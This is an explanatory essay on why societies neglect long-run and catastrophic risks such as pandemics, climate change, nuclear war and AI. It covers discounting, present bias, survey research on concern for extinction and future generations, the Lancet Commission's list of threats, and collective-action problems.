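# Why societies neglect long-run and catastrophic risks, and why known solutions go unused

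## What counts as neglecting a long-run risk?

A long-run risk is a danger whose harm would fall mostly years or decades after the choices that could reduce it. Climate change is the usual example. Pandemics, antibiotic-resistant infections, nuclear war and chronic disease also fit, and many researchers think advanced artificial intelligence does too. Economists, political scientists and psychologists have tried to explain why societies put off dealing with these dangers. Any explanation has to distinguish neglect from a reasonable decision to wait, because much inaction is reasonable.

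Short-termism means giving near-term outcomes more weight than a decision-maker's own stated aims would justify. A government that openly cares little about the year 2080, and spends accordingly, may be callous, but it is not short-termist in this sense. The political scientist Alan Jacobs uses the term "policy investment" for a policy that imposes costs soon in return for larger benefits later, such as a sea wall or a stockpile of masks. A catastrophic risk is a chance of harm that would set back a large part of humanity, with extinction as the extreme case.

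The adoption gap is the difference between how widely people use a solution known to work and how widely its benefits would justify using it. If a vaccine would be worth giving to 90 per cent of children and reaches 60 per cent, the gap is 30 percentage points. Bad outcomes alone do not establish a gap. *The Lancet Commission on improving population health post-COVID-19* (Rutter, Wabnitz and Nambiar, 2026) reports that a growing number of national and international commitments have failed to reduce non-communicable diseases, infectious outbreaks and environmental degradation. Non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes, kill more than 43 million people a year, 18 million of them under 70. Known measures could not prevent all of these deaths, and the adoption gap covers only those that existing measures would prevent if they reached more people.

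### Discounting

To compare a cost today with a harm decades away, economists mark the later sum down by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. That percentage is the discount rate. For a loss L that falls t years from now, at a rate r:

present value = L / (1 + r)^t

A loss of $100 million in 50 years is worth about $61 million today at a discount rate of 1 per cent, $23 million at 3 per cent, and $3.4 million at 7 per cent. So a planner who uses 7 per cent should refuse to spend even $4 million now to prevent a certain loss of $100 million, while a planner who uses 1 per cent should spend up to $61 million. The choice of rate matters even more if the loss is 100 years away, because it is then worth about $37 million today at 1 per cent and $115,000 at 7 per cent.

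Some reasons for discounting are uncontroversial. Money invested today usually grows, and future people will probably be richer, so a dollar will matter less to them. Other reasons are ethical. A common formula combines them as r = δ + ηg, where r is the discount rate, g is the growth rate of consumption, η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and δ is the rate at which benefits are discounted just for coming later. With growth of 2 per cent, setting δ at 0 and η at 1 gives a discount rate of 2 per cent, while setting δ at 1.5 per cent and η at 2 gives 5.5 per cent. Someone using the first rate would pay up to $37 million to avert the loss in the example, and someone using the second would pay about $7 million. The difference comes entirely from their choices of δ and η.

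The formula's ηg term discounts future losses on the assumption that economic growth will make future people richer. A disaster bad enough to leave them poorer than people today would make the term negative, so their wealth would no longer be a reason to discount their losses.

Present bias is an extra preference for what happens now, on top of a constant discount rate, and it leads people to reverse their own plans. A constant rate alone, however high, does not make anyone change their mind merely because time has passed. Suppose a city council could build a flood barrier for $6 million and get $8 million of benefit the year after, and that it marks down everything that does not happen this year by 30 per cent (ordinary discounting over a single year is small enough to ignore). When the council considers building next year, it marks down both sums, valuing the benefit at $5.6 million and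 the cost at $4.2 million, so it votes to go ahead. A year later, the cost is due immediately and counts as the full $6 million, while the benefit is still a year away and counts as $5.6 million. The council therefore postpones, and it can do this every year while sincerely intending to build each time.

A council with a very high but constant discount rate would have rejected the barrier at the outset and kept to that decision. Repeated postponement therefore suggests present bias, but only weakly, because a change of government or a budget crisis can also cause repeated delays. Experiments that measure the bias directly give better evidence.

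### A test for neglect

A society has neglected a risk if the danger was foreseeable, a workable measure existed, and the measure's expected benefit exceeded its cost at a stated discount rate. The comparison of benefit and cost looks like this:

p × s × L / (1 + r)^t > C

Here p is the probability of the harm, s the share of the loss that the measure would prevent, and C the cost today. If the earlier example's $100 million loss in 50 years has a probability of one half, and a measure costing $5 million today would prevent 80 per cent of it, the expected saving is $40 million in 50 years' time. That saving is worth $9.1 million today at a discount rate of 3 per cent, which justifies the spending, but only $1.4 million at 7 per cent, which does not. Anyone who calls it neglect to skip this measure must therefore defend a rate below the break-even point of about 4.2 per cent.

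A risk can be foreseeable even if nobody can say when it will happen. *Burden of disease scenarios for 204 countries and territories, 2022–2050*, a forecasting study from the Global Burden of Disease project, cites an estimate that the chance of another pandemic at least as large as COVID-19 is 2 to 3 per cent a year. If that chance stays constant, the chance of at least one such pandemic over 75 years is between 78 and 90 per cent, so governments would have no excuse for being surprised by one. But the estimate has to be based on what people knew at the time. Many expert warnings come to nothing, and picking out afterwards only the ones that came true makes every past government look negligent.

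"Workable" should also be defined narrowly, to mean only technically and administratively feasible. If political resistance made a measure unworkable, failing to adopt it because of that resistance would not count as neglect, even though such resistance is one of the things an account of neglect has to explain.

### Innocent explanations

Some inaction that looks like neglect is sensible waiting for cheaper technology. If the price of a $5 million measure is falling by 10 per cent a year, it will cost about $3 million in five years, and a society that faces a distant harm may be right to wait. A society that is really waiting can name the price at which it would buy, has a reason to fund research that makes the measure cheaper, and buys once the price falls far enough. If the price drops below that level and the society still does not act, waiting for cheaper technology does not explain its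 inaction. Waiting is also not sensible where harm builds up irreversibly in the meantime.

Neglect is harder to judge when the risk is truly uncertain. A wide range of estimates does not by itself justify doing nothing, since the expected loss can be large even when the lower bound is zero. Uncertainty can justify learning more before acting, provided that the learning is quick and the delay does little damage. It therefore matters whether the decision-maker made an effort to learn, such as by funding monitoring or research, or setting a date to review the decision. A government that cites uncertainty while cutting its surveillance budget is not very convincing, nor is one that refuses inexpensive precautions that would help across most of the range of estimates.

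More urgent needs can also justify leaving a long-run risk unaddressed. A health ministry that cannot afford to treat its current tuberculosis patients does nothing wrong by declining to stockpile for an influenza pandemic that may come in twenty years, provided it spends the money on something that does more good per dollar. If the money goes to something that does less good by the ministry's own measures, urgency was only the stated reason for not stockpiling. In practice the comparison is hard to make, because money saved on one programme can rarely be traced to another.

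Disagreement about values is probably the hardest to separate from neglect. People differ over δ, over how much animal suffering counts, and over whether a person who will never be born has lost anything. The fairest check is to run the inequality with the decision-maker's stated values. If a finance ministry's rulebook sets a rate of 3 per cent and the ministry keeps rejecting measures that pass at that rate, it is failing by its own standard. When a measure passes only on values that the decision-maker openly rejects, the disagreement is ethical, and calling it neglect assumes that the decision-maker's values are wrong. The check can miss cases in which officials adjust their stated values to fit a decision they have already made.

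### The Lancet Commission's list of threats

The Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health is the most ambitious recent attempt to assess which long-run dangers matter most and how much of their harm is avoidable. Its 35 members launched their findings in Berlin in October 2026. The co-chairs are Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, and Christopher Murray, who directs the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington. The final list of threats is much broader than the one IHME (2022) gave when it announced the project, which included pandemics, climate change, conflict, demographic change, high body mass index and antimicrobial resistance.

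According to the World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*, the Commission defines a threat as one of the largest causes of future health loss that policy can affect. It measures that loss in disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs), each of which is a year of healthy life lost to early death, illness or disability. For each threat, the Commission calculated the difference in DALYs between a plausible best future and a plausible worst one over the period from 2025 to 2100. According to HealthStat.gr's *Αυτές είναι οι μεγαλύτερες απειλές για τη Δημόσια Υγεία*, a threat is catastrophic if it could cause at least a billion DALYs by 2100, there are enough data to model it, and there is considerable scope for policy action. A billion DALYs is about twice the toll of COVID-19, according to El Espectador's *De la obesidad a una guerra nuclear*.

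Seventeen threats qualified, and the Commission arranged them in a pyramid. Nuclear conflict and malicious use of AI sit at the top because they could cause extinction. The other fifteen come below them and range from natural pandemics, climate change and conventional war to smoking, high blood pressure and low educational attainment. A further 99 diseases and risks, each with a projected burden above 500 million DALYs, form the next tier. "Catastrophic" has a different meaning here than in the definition given earlier. High blood pressure qualifies because its losses add up over 75 years, not because it could set humanity back in a single event.

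The table gives the largest avoidable losses with their uncertainty ranges. The ranges come from *Dall'obesità alla guerra nucleare*, a post on the Italian political blog Il Blog di Beppe Grillo. The blog is not an ideal source, but its central figures for AI and nuclear war match those in The Tribune's *Limiting warming to 1.8°C could prevent loss of 1.89 billion years*.

| Threat | Avoidable loss, 2025–2100 (billion DALYs) | Uncertainty range |
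|---|---|---|
| Obesity, poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 | 19.5–26.9 |
| Low educational attainment | 16.1 | 12.2–22.8 |
| Income inequality | 13.8 | 6.47–28.8 |
| Malicious use of AI | 10.4 | 0–15.6 |
| Nuclear conflict | 9.35 | 0–24.5 |
| Poor mental health | 9.35 | 6.34–13.0 |
| Unhealthy ageing | 8.26 | 6.38–10.6 |

The Commission asks people not to read these figures as a ranking, and Infobae's *La humanidad todavía tiene capacidad de actuar* (2026) adds that they are not predictions. Each figure is the difference between two scenarios, so it depends on how far apart the modellers set them. The figure for climate change is only 1.89 billion DALYs, the difference between 1.8°C and 4.4°C of warming. The count stops at 2100, though The Tribune notes that climate losses would keep compounding after that. The cut-off matters even more for extinction, which would also prevent all later generations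 from existing. El Espectador reports that the Commission wants extinction risks to get special attention even where their central estimates are lower.

The AI and nuclear figures also rest on a different kind of evidence. The Commission had no historical record to model, so it relied on expert judgement and weighted the harm by its probability. Il Blog di Beppe Grillo reports that one group of forecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 0.4 per cent, while AI specialists put it at 3 per cent. The choice of estimate makes a large difference to the expected harm, as a rough calculation shows, though this is not the Commission's own method. The Commission projects that world population will peak at about 9.5 billion in 2064. Extinction in that year would erase roughly 340 billion life-years by 2100, so the expected loss is about 10 billion life-years at 3 per cent and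 about 1.4 billion at 0.4 per cent. The AI category is also broader than its name suggests, because it includes loss of control over unaligned AI systems, according to a passage of the report quoted in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*.

Part of the 16.1 billion for education comes from lower disease rates, El Espectador explains, and part comes from lower fertility, which reduces years of illness by making the future population smaller. Whether the second part is a health gain in the same sense as a cured disease is a value judgment on which reasonable people differ. The rows also overlap, since obesity raises the risk of unhealthy ageing and poverty raises the risk of nearly everything, so their figures can't simply be added up.

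The Commission's exclusions also depended on its criteria. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, a summary of an interview with the co-chair, reports that the Commission excluded meteors and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), the latter because it was too early to include. Another survey, the *Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026*, does mention asteroids, according to Earth Commission's *Commissioners Among Authors of Global Risks Report* (2025).

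The Commission's numbers help estimate how much harm policy could avoid, for the test above. They do not include the cost of avoiding that harm, and some of the interventions the Commission has in mind do not exist yet. A place on the list is therefore a reason to look for neglect but does not prove it.

### Five proposed causes

The Commission thinks some of the failure is real. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* quotes it describing known threats for which "protection plans were in place, yet effective action failed".

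Researchers have offered five main explanations for failures of this kind. The psychological explanation is that people respond weakly to distant, abstract or very large harms, and so ask for too little protection. Free-riding, which means enjoying a shared benefit while leaving others to provide it, could prevent a risk from being reduced even if everyone wanted it to be. Electoral incentives may discourage politicians from making policy investments, whose costs arrive before the next election and whose benefits arrive after it. This problem is central to Jacobs's theory. Organised opposition comes from concentrated interests, a few parties that each have much at stake and can defeat a much larger group whose members each have only a little at stake. Weak institutions may lack the authority, money or staying power to carry out a measure that everyone has agreed on.

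Several of these obstacles can operate at once, so a researcher can easily find evidence for whichever one they look for. It is more useful to identify the binding obstacle, the one whose removal would by itself lead to wider use of a known solution.

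## How much do people care about the future and about catastrophe?

If societies neglect long-run risks because of errors in how people think, those errors should appear when researchers question individuals. Experiments do find such errors, though some are smaller than popular accounts suggest. Surveys also find considerable concern for people who will live centuries from now, and a widespread belief that others do not share it.

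### Present bias

Some of the clearest evidence of present bias comes from experiments with work rather than money. For *Working over Time* (2015), the economists Ned Augenblick, Muriel Niederle and Charles Sprenger had Berkeley students divide tedious tasks, such as transcribing blurred Greek letters, between two dates. The students chose once in advance and again when the first date arrived. Without present bias, the two choices should match on average, but the second time, the students moved work from the first date to the later one. Economists express present bias as β, a multiplier on the value of everything after the present, so a β of 1 means no bias. The 80 students in the main analysis had a β of about 0.89 for work and about 0.97 for money.

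The city council that kept postponing its $6 million flood barrier had a β of 0.7. With a β of 0.89, it would value the $8 million benefit at $7.1 million and consider the barrier worth building. It might still put off building. Delaying the cost by a year makes it feel about $0.7 million smaller, so a council that expects to build next year will wait if it thinks another unprotected year will do less damage than that. A year later, it can reason the same way. Present bias of the size measured in experiments can therefore explain why governments keep postponing precautions against slow-building risks, since any single year of delay does little damage. It does not explain why a government would reject outright a precaution worth several times its cost.

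Taisuke Imai, Tom Rutter and Colin Camerer pooled 220 estimates from 28 articles in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (2021) and found present bias on average. They also found wide variation between studies and a modest tendency to over-report the effect. These experiments mostly deal with people's own rewards and chores over days or weeks, and such choices differ greatly from a legislature's decision about the year 2080.

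### Large numbers and rare events

People respond weakly to the number of victims. In the best-known demonstration, *Measuring Natural Resource Damages with Contingent Valuation* (1993), William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. The oil company Exxon funded the research and had an interest in showing that such surveys were unreliable. Many later surveys found that people would pay more for larger benefits, though usually much less than in proportion, which supports weak sensitivity to numbers rather than total insensitivity.

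In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 1,000 Americans how likely human extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should become society's highest priority. The median answer was 20 per cent among those asked only this question, and 9.5 per cent among those who first answered the same question about a city of one million people. Thinking about the smaller disaster evidently made the stakes of the larger one clearer.

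It did not change how people wanted to divide resources. On a scale from −3 (strongly prioritise a current issue such as healthcare) to +3 (strongly prioritise reducing extinction risk), the two groups averaged 0.54 and 0.64, a difference of 0.07 standard deviations, which chance could easily produce. In another experiment with 568 Americans, the researchers taught one group to multiply the probability of an event by its consequences. The training did not meaningfully change priorities (−0.69 with it, −0.68 without), but it lowered the median estimate of extinction risk from 12 to 5 per cent.

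One plausible explanation, according to Coleman and colleagues, is that people's priorities are relatively fixed, but their results give some reason to doubt this. People who received no intervention averaged 0.54 in one experiment and −0.68 in the other, a far larger difference than either intervention made. The group that leaned towards preventing extinction had just imagined a danger that would kill everyone if it struck. People's priorities may therefore depend a good deal on what they have just been thinking about, although the two samples could also have differed in other ways.

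How much people neglect rare dangers depends on how they learn about them. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (2004), Ralph Hertwig and colleagues gave 100 students choices such as a certain loss of 3 or a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Half the students read the probabilities, and 64 per cent of them took the certain loss. The other half could try each option as often as they liked before choosing, and only 28 per cent of them took the certain loss. Most tried the options only a few times, and someone who samples the risky option seven times has a 48 per cent chance of never seeing the large loss. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (2018), by Dirk Wulff and colleagues, covered more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. It confirmed the difference and identified small samples as the largest cause.

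A working life is also a small sample of rare events. If another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 has the 2 to 3 per cent yearly chance given earlier, an official has a 40 to 55 per cent chance of not seeing one in a 30-year career. An official who relied on experience alone could reasonably conclude that such pandemics don't happen.

When researchers ask for a number, though, people give extinction more than a negligible probability. Coleman and colleagues found a median estimate for this century of 5 per cent among 185 Americans and 15 per cent among 143 Chinese respondents. They compare this with a survey of 80 specialists, whose median was 6 per cent. The public's answers are probably fragile, since only 3 per cent of participants in an earlier study expected extinction within 100 years. Taken at face value, the estimates suggest that the obstacle is how likely people think extinction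 must be before it warrants action. The median probability at which respondents said it would deserve top priority was 30 per cent in the same American sample and 40 per cent in the Chinese one.

### Is extinction uniquely bad?

The philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a test of whether people value humanity's future separately from the lives of those alive now. It compares no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, and one that kills everyone. Someone who counts only the immediate deaths should see a bigger difference between the first two outcomes than between the last two. Someone who cares mainly about the lost future should see the bigger difference between the last two, because humanity could recover from near-extinction.

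Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put this comparison to 1,251 British adults and then to 855 Americans, with near-extinction meaning the death of 80 per cent of the world's population. They counted people as finding extinction uniquely bad if they thought going from 80 per cent dead to 100 per cent was worse than going from no deaths to 80 per cent. Each person saw either the basic comparison or one of four variations. Two variations replaced human deaths with zebras dying or people becoming sterile, so that the immediate suffering would dominate less. A third asked people to remember the long-term consequences and pointed out that survivors could recover and go on to a long future. The fourth described that future as very long and better than today in every way.

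| Version | UK: extinction uniquely bad | US: extinction uniquely bad |
|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die | 44% | 35% |
| People become sterile | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Very long and very good future | 77% | 67% |

These percentages include only people who ranked no catastrophe as the best outcome and extinction as the worst. Between 8 and 22 per cent of each group ranked the outcomes differently and were left out. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, 78 per cent called extinction bad, and respondents on average rated humanity's need to prevent it at 6.0 out of 7, so the low figures in the first row do not mean that people are indifferent to extinction.

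The reminder added 27 percentage points in Britain and 21 in the United States. So perhaps a fifth to a quarter of people hold a view about extinction that they do not apply unless someone raises the subject, which looks like short-termism by their own standards. Some of them, though, may have taken the reminder as a hint about the answer the researchers wanted. The people who did not change their answer after the reminder may have considered the future and decided that present lives matter more, which would be a disagreement about values rather than an oversight.

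The description of a very good future is harder to interpret, because it changes what humanity would lose and also draws attention to it. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans what they expected, the average answer was that the future would be about as good as the present. The high figures in the last row therefore show what people would think if they were far more optimistic.

The main pattern also appeared among 196 Oxford students, where the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from 37 per cent with the plain description to 77 per cent when the future was described as very good. The sterility result is less secure, because the American difference just missed statistical significance. The original team ran all these replications. To check whether the question measures anything that matters outside a survey, the team put it to 71 people who considered reducing existential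 risk the most important cause. Of those who ranked the outcomes as expected, 86 per cent found extinction uniquely bad without prompting, though many of them had probably already read Parfit's argument.

### Concern that others underestimate

In *Americans Underestimate National Levels of Concern for Future Generations*, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2026) asked about 500 US adults which generations deserve at least some moral concern, from the present one to the 50th after it, counting 25 years for each. On average, concern ran out after 28 generations, or about 700 years. A second sample of about 500 guessed that it ran out after 21, or 175 years sooner. The first sample also thought society should consider 17 generations in its collective decisions and elected officials should consider 16 when making laws, while the second sample guessed 13 for both.

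These differences are examples of a perception gap, the difference between what people want and what others believe they want. They are small, at 0.24 to 0.35 standard deviations. The average of 28 generations is also a poor guide to what a typical person thinks. The answers have a standard deviation of 21, whereas answers spread evenly from 0 to 50 would have one of about 14, so many people must have answered near the ends of the scale. "Some moral concern" may also mean very little concern, since a person can include the 28th generation and still give its interests almost no weight.

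The gap between actual and perceived support is much wider for policies. Law, Gittle and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping and Increasing Americans' Actual and Perceived Support for Initiatives Protecting Future Generations*, asked 1,000 US adults about 20 policies, including long-term assessments of new laws and a research council for the future. Between 70 and 87 per cent supported each one. A second sample of 1,000 underestimated that support by 28 to 46 percentage points, or 0.93 to 1.70 standard deviations.

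The measured support is probably too high. The researchers picked the 20 most popular measures from 50, and the answer scale had no neutral option, so anyone leaning slightly in favour counted as a supporter. Many of the measures would also cost respondents almost nothing. The least popular was a law to shift from fossil fuels to renewable energy, which 48 per cent of Republicans supported.

Raising people's concern for future generations seems to do little to increase their support for policies. Law, Gittle and colleagues had participants imagine leaving broken glass on a path where a child would later walk, and asked whether it mattered if the injury came in a week or a century. In a nationally representative sample of about 1,000, the exercise raised concern for future generations by 0.32 standard deviations but support for policies by only 0.06, which was not statistically significant.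 An earlier online experiment had found an effect on support of 0.21. Correcting people's misperceptions of public support looks more promising. In an experiment with 796 adults, people who saw the true levels of public support became more supportive. However, the researchers asked them immediately afterwards, and people can easily say in a survey that they agree with the majority.

The best-documented perception gap concerns climate policy. *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support* (Sparkman, Geiger and Weber, 2022) reports a survey in which 6,119 US adults estimated national support for four policies, including a carbon tax and a requirement for fully renewable electricity. Polls using the same descriptions put actual support at 66 to 80 per cent, but the average guesses were 37 to 43 per cent, an error of 0.91 to 1.48 standard deviations.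 People in every state guessed too low. Republicans guessed lowest, but the average Democrat also thought that most of the country was opposed. Congressional staff have made similar mistakes about their own districts.

An obvious explanation is that people mix with others who agree with them and take those acquaintances as typical. Landgren, Nagpal and colleagues (2026), in *Can homophily explain public underestimation of climate policy support?*, checked this by comparing the same survey with mathematical models of social networks. In one model, where two-thirds of the population support a policy and people judge national opinion from those they are connected to, the estimate a supporter makes is:

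supporters' estimate = 2a / (2a + b)

Here a is the chance that a supporter is connected to any given fellow supporter, and b is the chance that a supporter is connected to any given opponent. If the two are equal, supporters estimate correctly that 67 per cent of people agree with them. If supporters prefer each other's company, a is larger than b and they guess too high. For them to guess 40 per cent, b would have to be three times a, and there is no good evidence that it is.

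People who are unsure might also move their guesses towards 50 per cent, but that alone would not bring the average guess below 50. Landgren and colleagues could reproduce the pattern more easily by assuming that the media give too much space to opponents, but research on US television has found no clear overall tilt towards them. The cause of this well-established error therefore remains uncertain. People may misjudge others' concern about future generations for a simpler reason. Law and Syropoulos suggest in The Conversation (2026) that people rarely voice this concern in conversation, the media or politics, so others see little evidence of it.

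### Why majority concern may not become majority priority

Issues would still compete for attention and money even if everyone knew how concerned others were. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 63 per cent of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When a different group ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, below healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. Similarly, roughly 60 per cent of Americans worry about climate change, but only about 35 per cent call it a top national priority, against about 75 per cent for the economy. Part of the gap between worry and priority comes from the wording, since "top priority" sets a higher bar.

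Yoon and Yang (2026), in *Social learning drives underprioritization of collective challenges*, propose a mechanism that could produce the rest. Their model starts from the idea that people learn about some problems, such as rising prices, mostly from their own experience, and about others, such as climate change, mostly from each other. Within a group, the share of people who become concerned about an issue is:

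concern = (1 − s) × severity + s × peer response

Severity runs from 0 to 1 and equals the share of people who would be concerned if everyone judged from experience. The weight s is how much people rely on others. The peer response exaggerates majorities, so it is close to 0 when few members of the group are already concerned and close to 1 when most are.

Suppose a society consists of two equal groups, such as political parties, whose members learn only from their own side. An issue has a severity of 0.6, and s, the weight on the peer response, is 0.8. Concern settles at 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.12 in a group where the peer response is near 0, and at 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.92 in a group where it is near 1. The average is 0.52, so a slight majority is concerned. Concern about an equally severe issue that people learn about only from experience is higher, at 0.60 in both groups. Under the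 rule that Yoon and Yang use to turn concern into priority, society would favour the socially learned issue with a probability of about 42 per cent.

When severity is low, society gives the socially learned issue too much priority instead of too little. With a severity of 0.3 and the same s, concern is 0.06 in one group and 0.86 in the other. The average is 0.46, compared with 0.30 for an issue learned from experience. In both cases, the split between the groups pulls average concern towards one half.

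If a problem gradually worsens, people's low concern in the early years reinforces itself, and the priority they give the problem can lag well behind its severity. Contact between the groups helps, but Yoon and Yang found that the amount needed depends on when it starts. In their simulations, contact from the outset prevented the split when each member of the other group had a fifth as much influence on a person as each member of their own. Once the groups had settled into opposite views, the same amount changed almost nothing, but raising it to half brought them together.

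These results come from a model whose values Yoon and Yang chose to illustrate how it behaves, without fitting them to data. They assume that people who learn from experience judge severity correctly on average, which is a strange assumption for a catastrophe that nobody alive has experienced. The model also depends on two groups whose views have diverged. This describes American opinion on climate change reasonably well, but not concern for future generations, which is much less partisan according to Law and Syropoulos.

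## Why can a risk that everyone wants reduced go unreduced?

A society could agree that a risk deserves priority and still not reduce it. Reducing a risk takes more from some people than they gain, while others benefit without contributing, so the risk can remain even when each party acts sensibly from its own point of view.

### Free-riding

Suppose ten countries face a common danger, such as a new disease. Each can pay 10 for a measure, perhaps a laboratory to detect outbreaks, that is worth 3 to every one of the ten. The measure is worthwhile because it brings 30 in total. But a country that acts alone gets back only 3 and loses 7. If all ten act, each pays 10, receives 30 and gains 20.

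Cooperation is unstable despite that gain of 20, because a country that drops out while the other nine carry on saves 10 and loses only 3, ending up with 27. Whatever the others do, each country is 7 better off not paying, and if they all reason this way, they all get nothing. This can happen even if everyone judges the danger correctly and cares enough about the future.

If countries agreed that each would pay only as long as the others did, each would choose between gaining 20 and gaining nothing. Even four countries could gain 2 each from such a pact, while the other six benefited for free. A single large country would pay for the measure alone if it were worth more than 10 to that country. However, in Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, written a year after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner argues that small and poor countries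 hold back in the hope that rich ones will pay, and that rich countries hesitate because paying would reward the others for holding back.

The economist Mancur Olson built a general theory on the logic of free-riding in *The Logic of Collective Action*, but societies often overcome the problem. Elinor Ostrom and others have shown that communities can prevent the overuse of shared resources by monitoring and punishing it, as the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener notes in *Book Reviews* (2005). Governments also agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Anyone who blames free-riding for a particular failure therefore has to explain why no such arrangement emerged. Researchers dispute whether free-riding accounts for slow action on climate change.

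### Leaving costs to later generations

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner argues that the problem is harder when the parties live at different times. Suppose each generation can pay 10 to spare the next one a loss of 30, for example by storing its nuclear waste safely. If every generation did so, each would gain 20 except the first, which would pay 10 and get nothing in return. Later generations would also be tempted to keep their 10, because by the time they choose, their predecessors have already protected them or failed to. Countries can threaten to stop contributing if others stop, but a generation can't threaten people who have died or bargain with people not yet born. *Policymaking for Posterity* lists nuclear waste, reform of benefits for the elderly and protection from asteroids among the choices with consequences this distant.

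Government debt can partly solve this problem. The present generation could borrow the 10 and leave the next generation to repay it out of its gain of 30. Even if interest doubled the debt, the next generation would be 10 better off and the present one would have given up nothing. But later generations cannot stop the present one from borrowing the money and spending it on itself.

People may store nuclear waste carelessly because the harm would fall on later generations, but that cannot explain why people fail to protect themselves. Another pandemic on the scale of COVID-19 could start in any year, so people alive today would get much of the benefit of preparing for it.

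### Concentrated and diffuse interests

A rule that costs ten firms $100 million each and gives 100 million people $20 each is worth having, because its benefits total $2 billion and its costs $1 billion. Olson's theory explains why it may still fail. Suppose a $5 million campaign can change the rule's chance of passing by 10 percentage points in either direction. A campaign against the rule is worth $10 million to each firm, so any one of them would pay for it alone. A campaign in favour is worth $200 million to the public but only $2 to each person. Five cents from everyone would cover the cost, but no individual's five cents decides whether the campaign happens, and most people will never hear of the rule.

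According to the political scientist James Q. Wilson, policies with concentrated costs and diffuse benefits tend to pass only when someone, such as a campaigner or an ambitious legislator, takes up the public's cause. Wiener gives the US Clean Air Act and the ozone agreement as examples of such policies that passed, and says that either Olson's theory is wrong or these policies secretly served special interests. The second possibility makes the theory hard to test, because almost any law benefits some firm. A fair test would have to identify the interested firms before the vote.

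Some neglected risks have no organised opponents. No industry profits from asteroid impacts, yet Posner's article reports that NASA was spending only $4 million of a budget of more than $10 billion on mapping large asteroids that come dangerously close to Earth. NASA has since spent far more on this work. Asteroid defence benefits everyone on Earth, so its beneficiaries are about as diffuse as a group can be. Their failure to organise could leave the risk neglected even if no one lobbies against reducing it.

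### Harm beyond what a firm can pay

If firms had to pay for all the harm they caused, they would have good reason to take precautions even if their victims never organised. But a court can take no more than a firm owns. Suppose a firm with $1 billion in assets creates a 1 per cent chance of $100 billion in harm. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the firm's expected payment is at most $10 million, because it would go bankrupt after paying its $1 billion.

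A firm worth $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion in an accident, even if the accident does $100 billion in damage. If the chance of such an accident is 1%, safety equipment that halves it would save society $500 million on average but save the firm only $5 million, so the firm would not buy the equipment for $50 million. Equipment that reduced the damage to $10 billion would save the firm nothing, since it would go bankrupt either way. Competition adds to the problem because a firm that buys the equipment anyway has higher costs than its rivals. Developers of advanced AI may face similar pressure.

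The victims could pay the firm to be more careful. According to *Environmental Risk Management Through Insurance*, they rarely do because people may not know that they are exposed, and a contract between a polluter and many scattered victims may cost too much to arrange. A government could instead require insurance against the whole loss, or tax the firm for the expected harm beyond its assets, which is $990 million in this example. Few firms of that size could afford such a tax, and an activity that earns too little to cover it is not worth the risk.

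These remedies require someone to estimate the risk. Viscusi and Zeckhauser, in *Addressing Catastrophic Risks*, note that catastrophes are rare and sometimes far larger than any before them, which makes their probability and size hard to predict. They also warn against trying to eliminate every source of catastrophe. They think bans on activities such as deepwater drilling are often undesirable, even though a drilling ban would prevent some disasters.

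### Why rare catastrophes get little attention

Posner reasons that if a tsunami like the one in 2004 strikes once a century and kills 250,000 people, it kills an average of 2,500 people a year. Sirens, emergency broadcasts and lessons on the warning signs would have saved many of the victims, and he thinks they would have cost less than any reasonable estimate of the average yearly loss. But Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, compares yearly costs with yearly expected losses and concludes that moving people away from the coast would usually cost more than it was worth.

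Posner's *Public policy towards catastrophe* (2008) gives several reasons why governments neglect even the cheap measures. A politician with a few years in office will probably leave before a rare disaster happens. Posner uses the New Orleans flood of 2005 as an example. A risk of 0.33 per cent a year comes to almost 10 per cent over thirty years, but only about 1.3 per cent over a four-year term. Officials also have too much to attend to and ignore risks that seem too small, and the governments of poor countries are often too weak or corrupt to act. According to *Getting around to disaster prevention*, in Maclean's, Posner also thinks people are more likely to put off prevention if they believe they can repair the damage afterwards, or if nobody can give an objective probability.

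*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) contrasts rare catastrophes with the "tragedy of the commons", in which many users run down a shared resource such as a fishery. Shrinking catches and rising prices warn users of overfishing, and they have time to agree on limits. With rare catastrophes, societies have little or no experience to learn from. The usual means of deterrence can also fail. No insurer could pay out after a catastrophe that destroyed the economy, and the threat of a lawsuit would not deter someone whose mistake would also destroy the courts. Wiener argues that the inability to learn from experience is a better reason to act in advance than scientific uncertainty is.

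In *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on AI or biotechnology policy. Several said that governments tend to improve protection only after a disaster of some size. The researchers found interviewees partly through trusted contacts, so the group may have been unusually worried about these risks.

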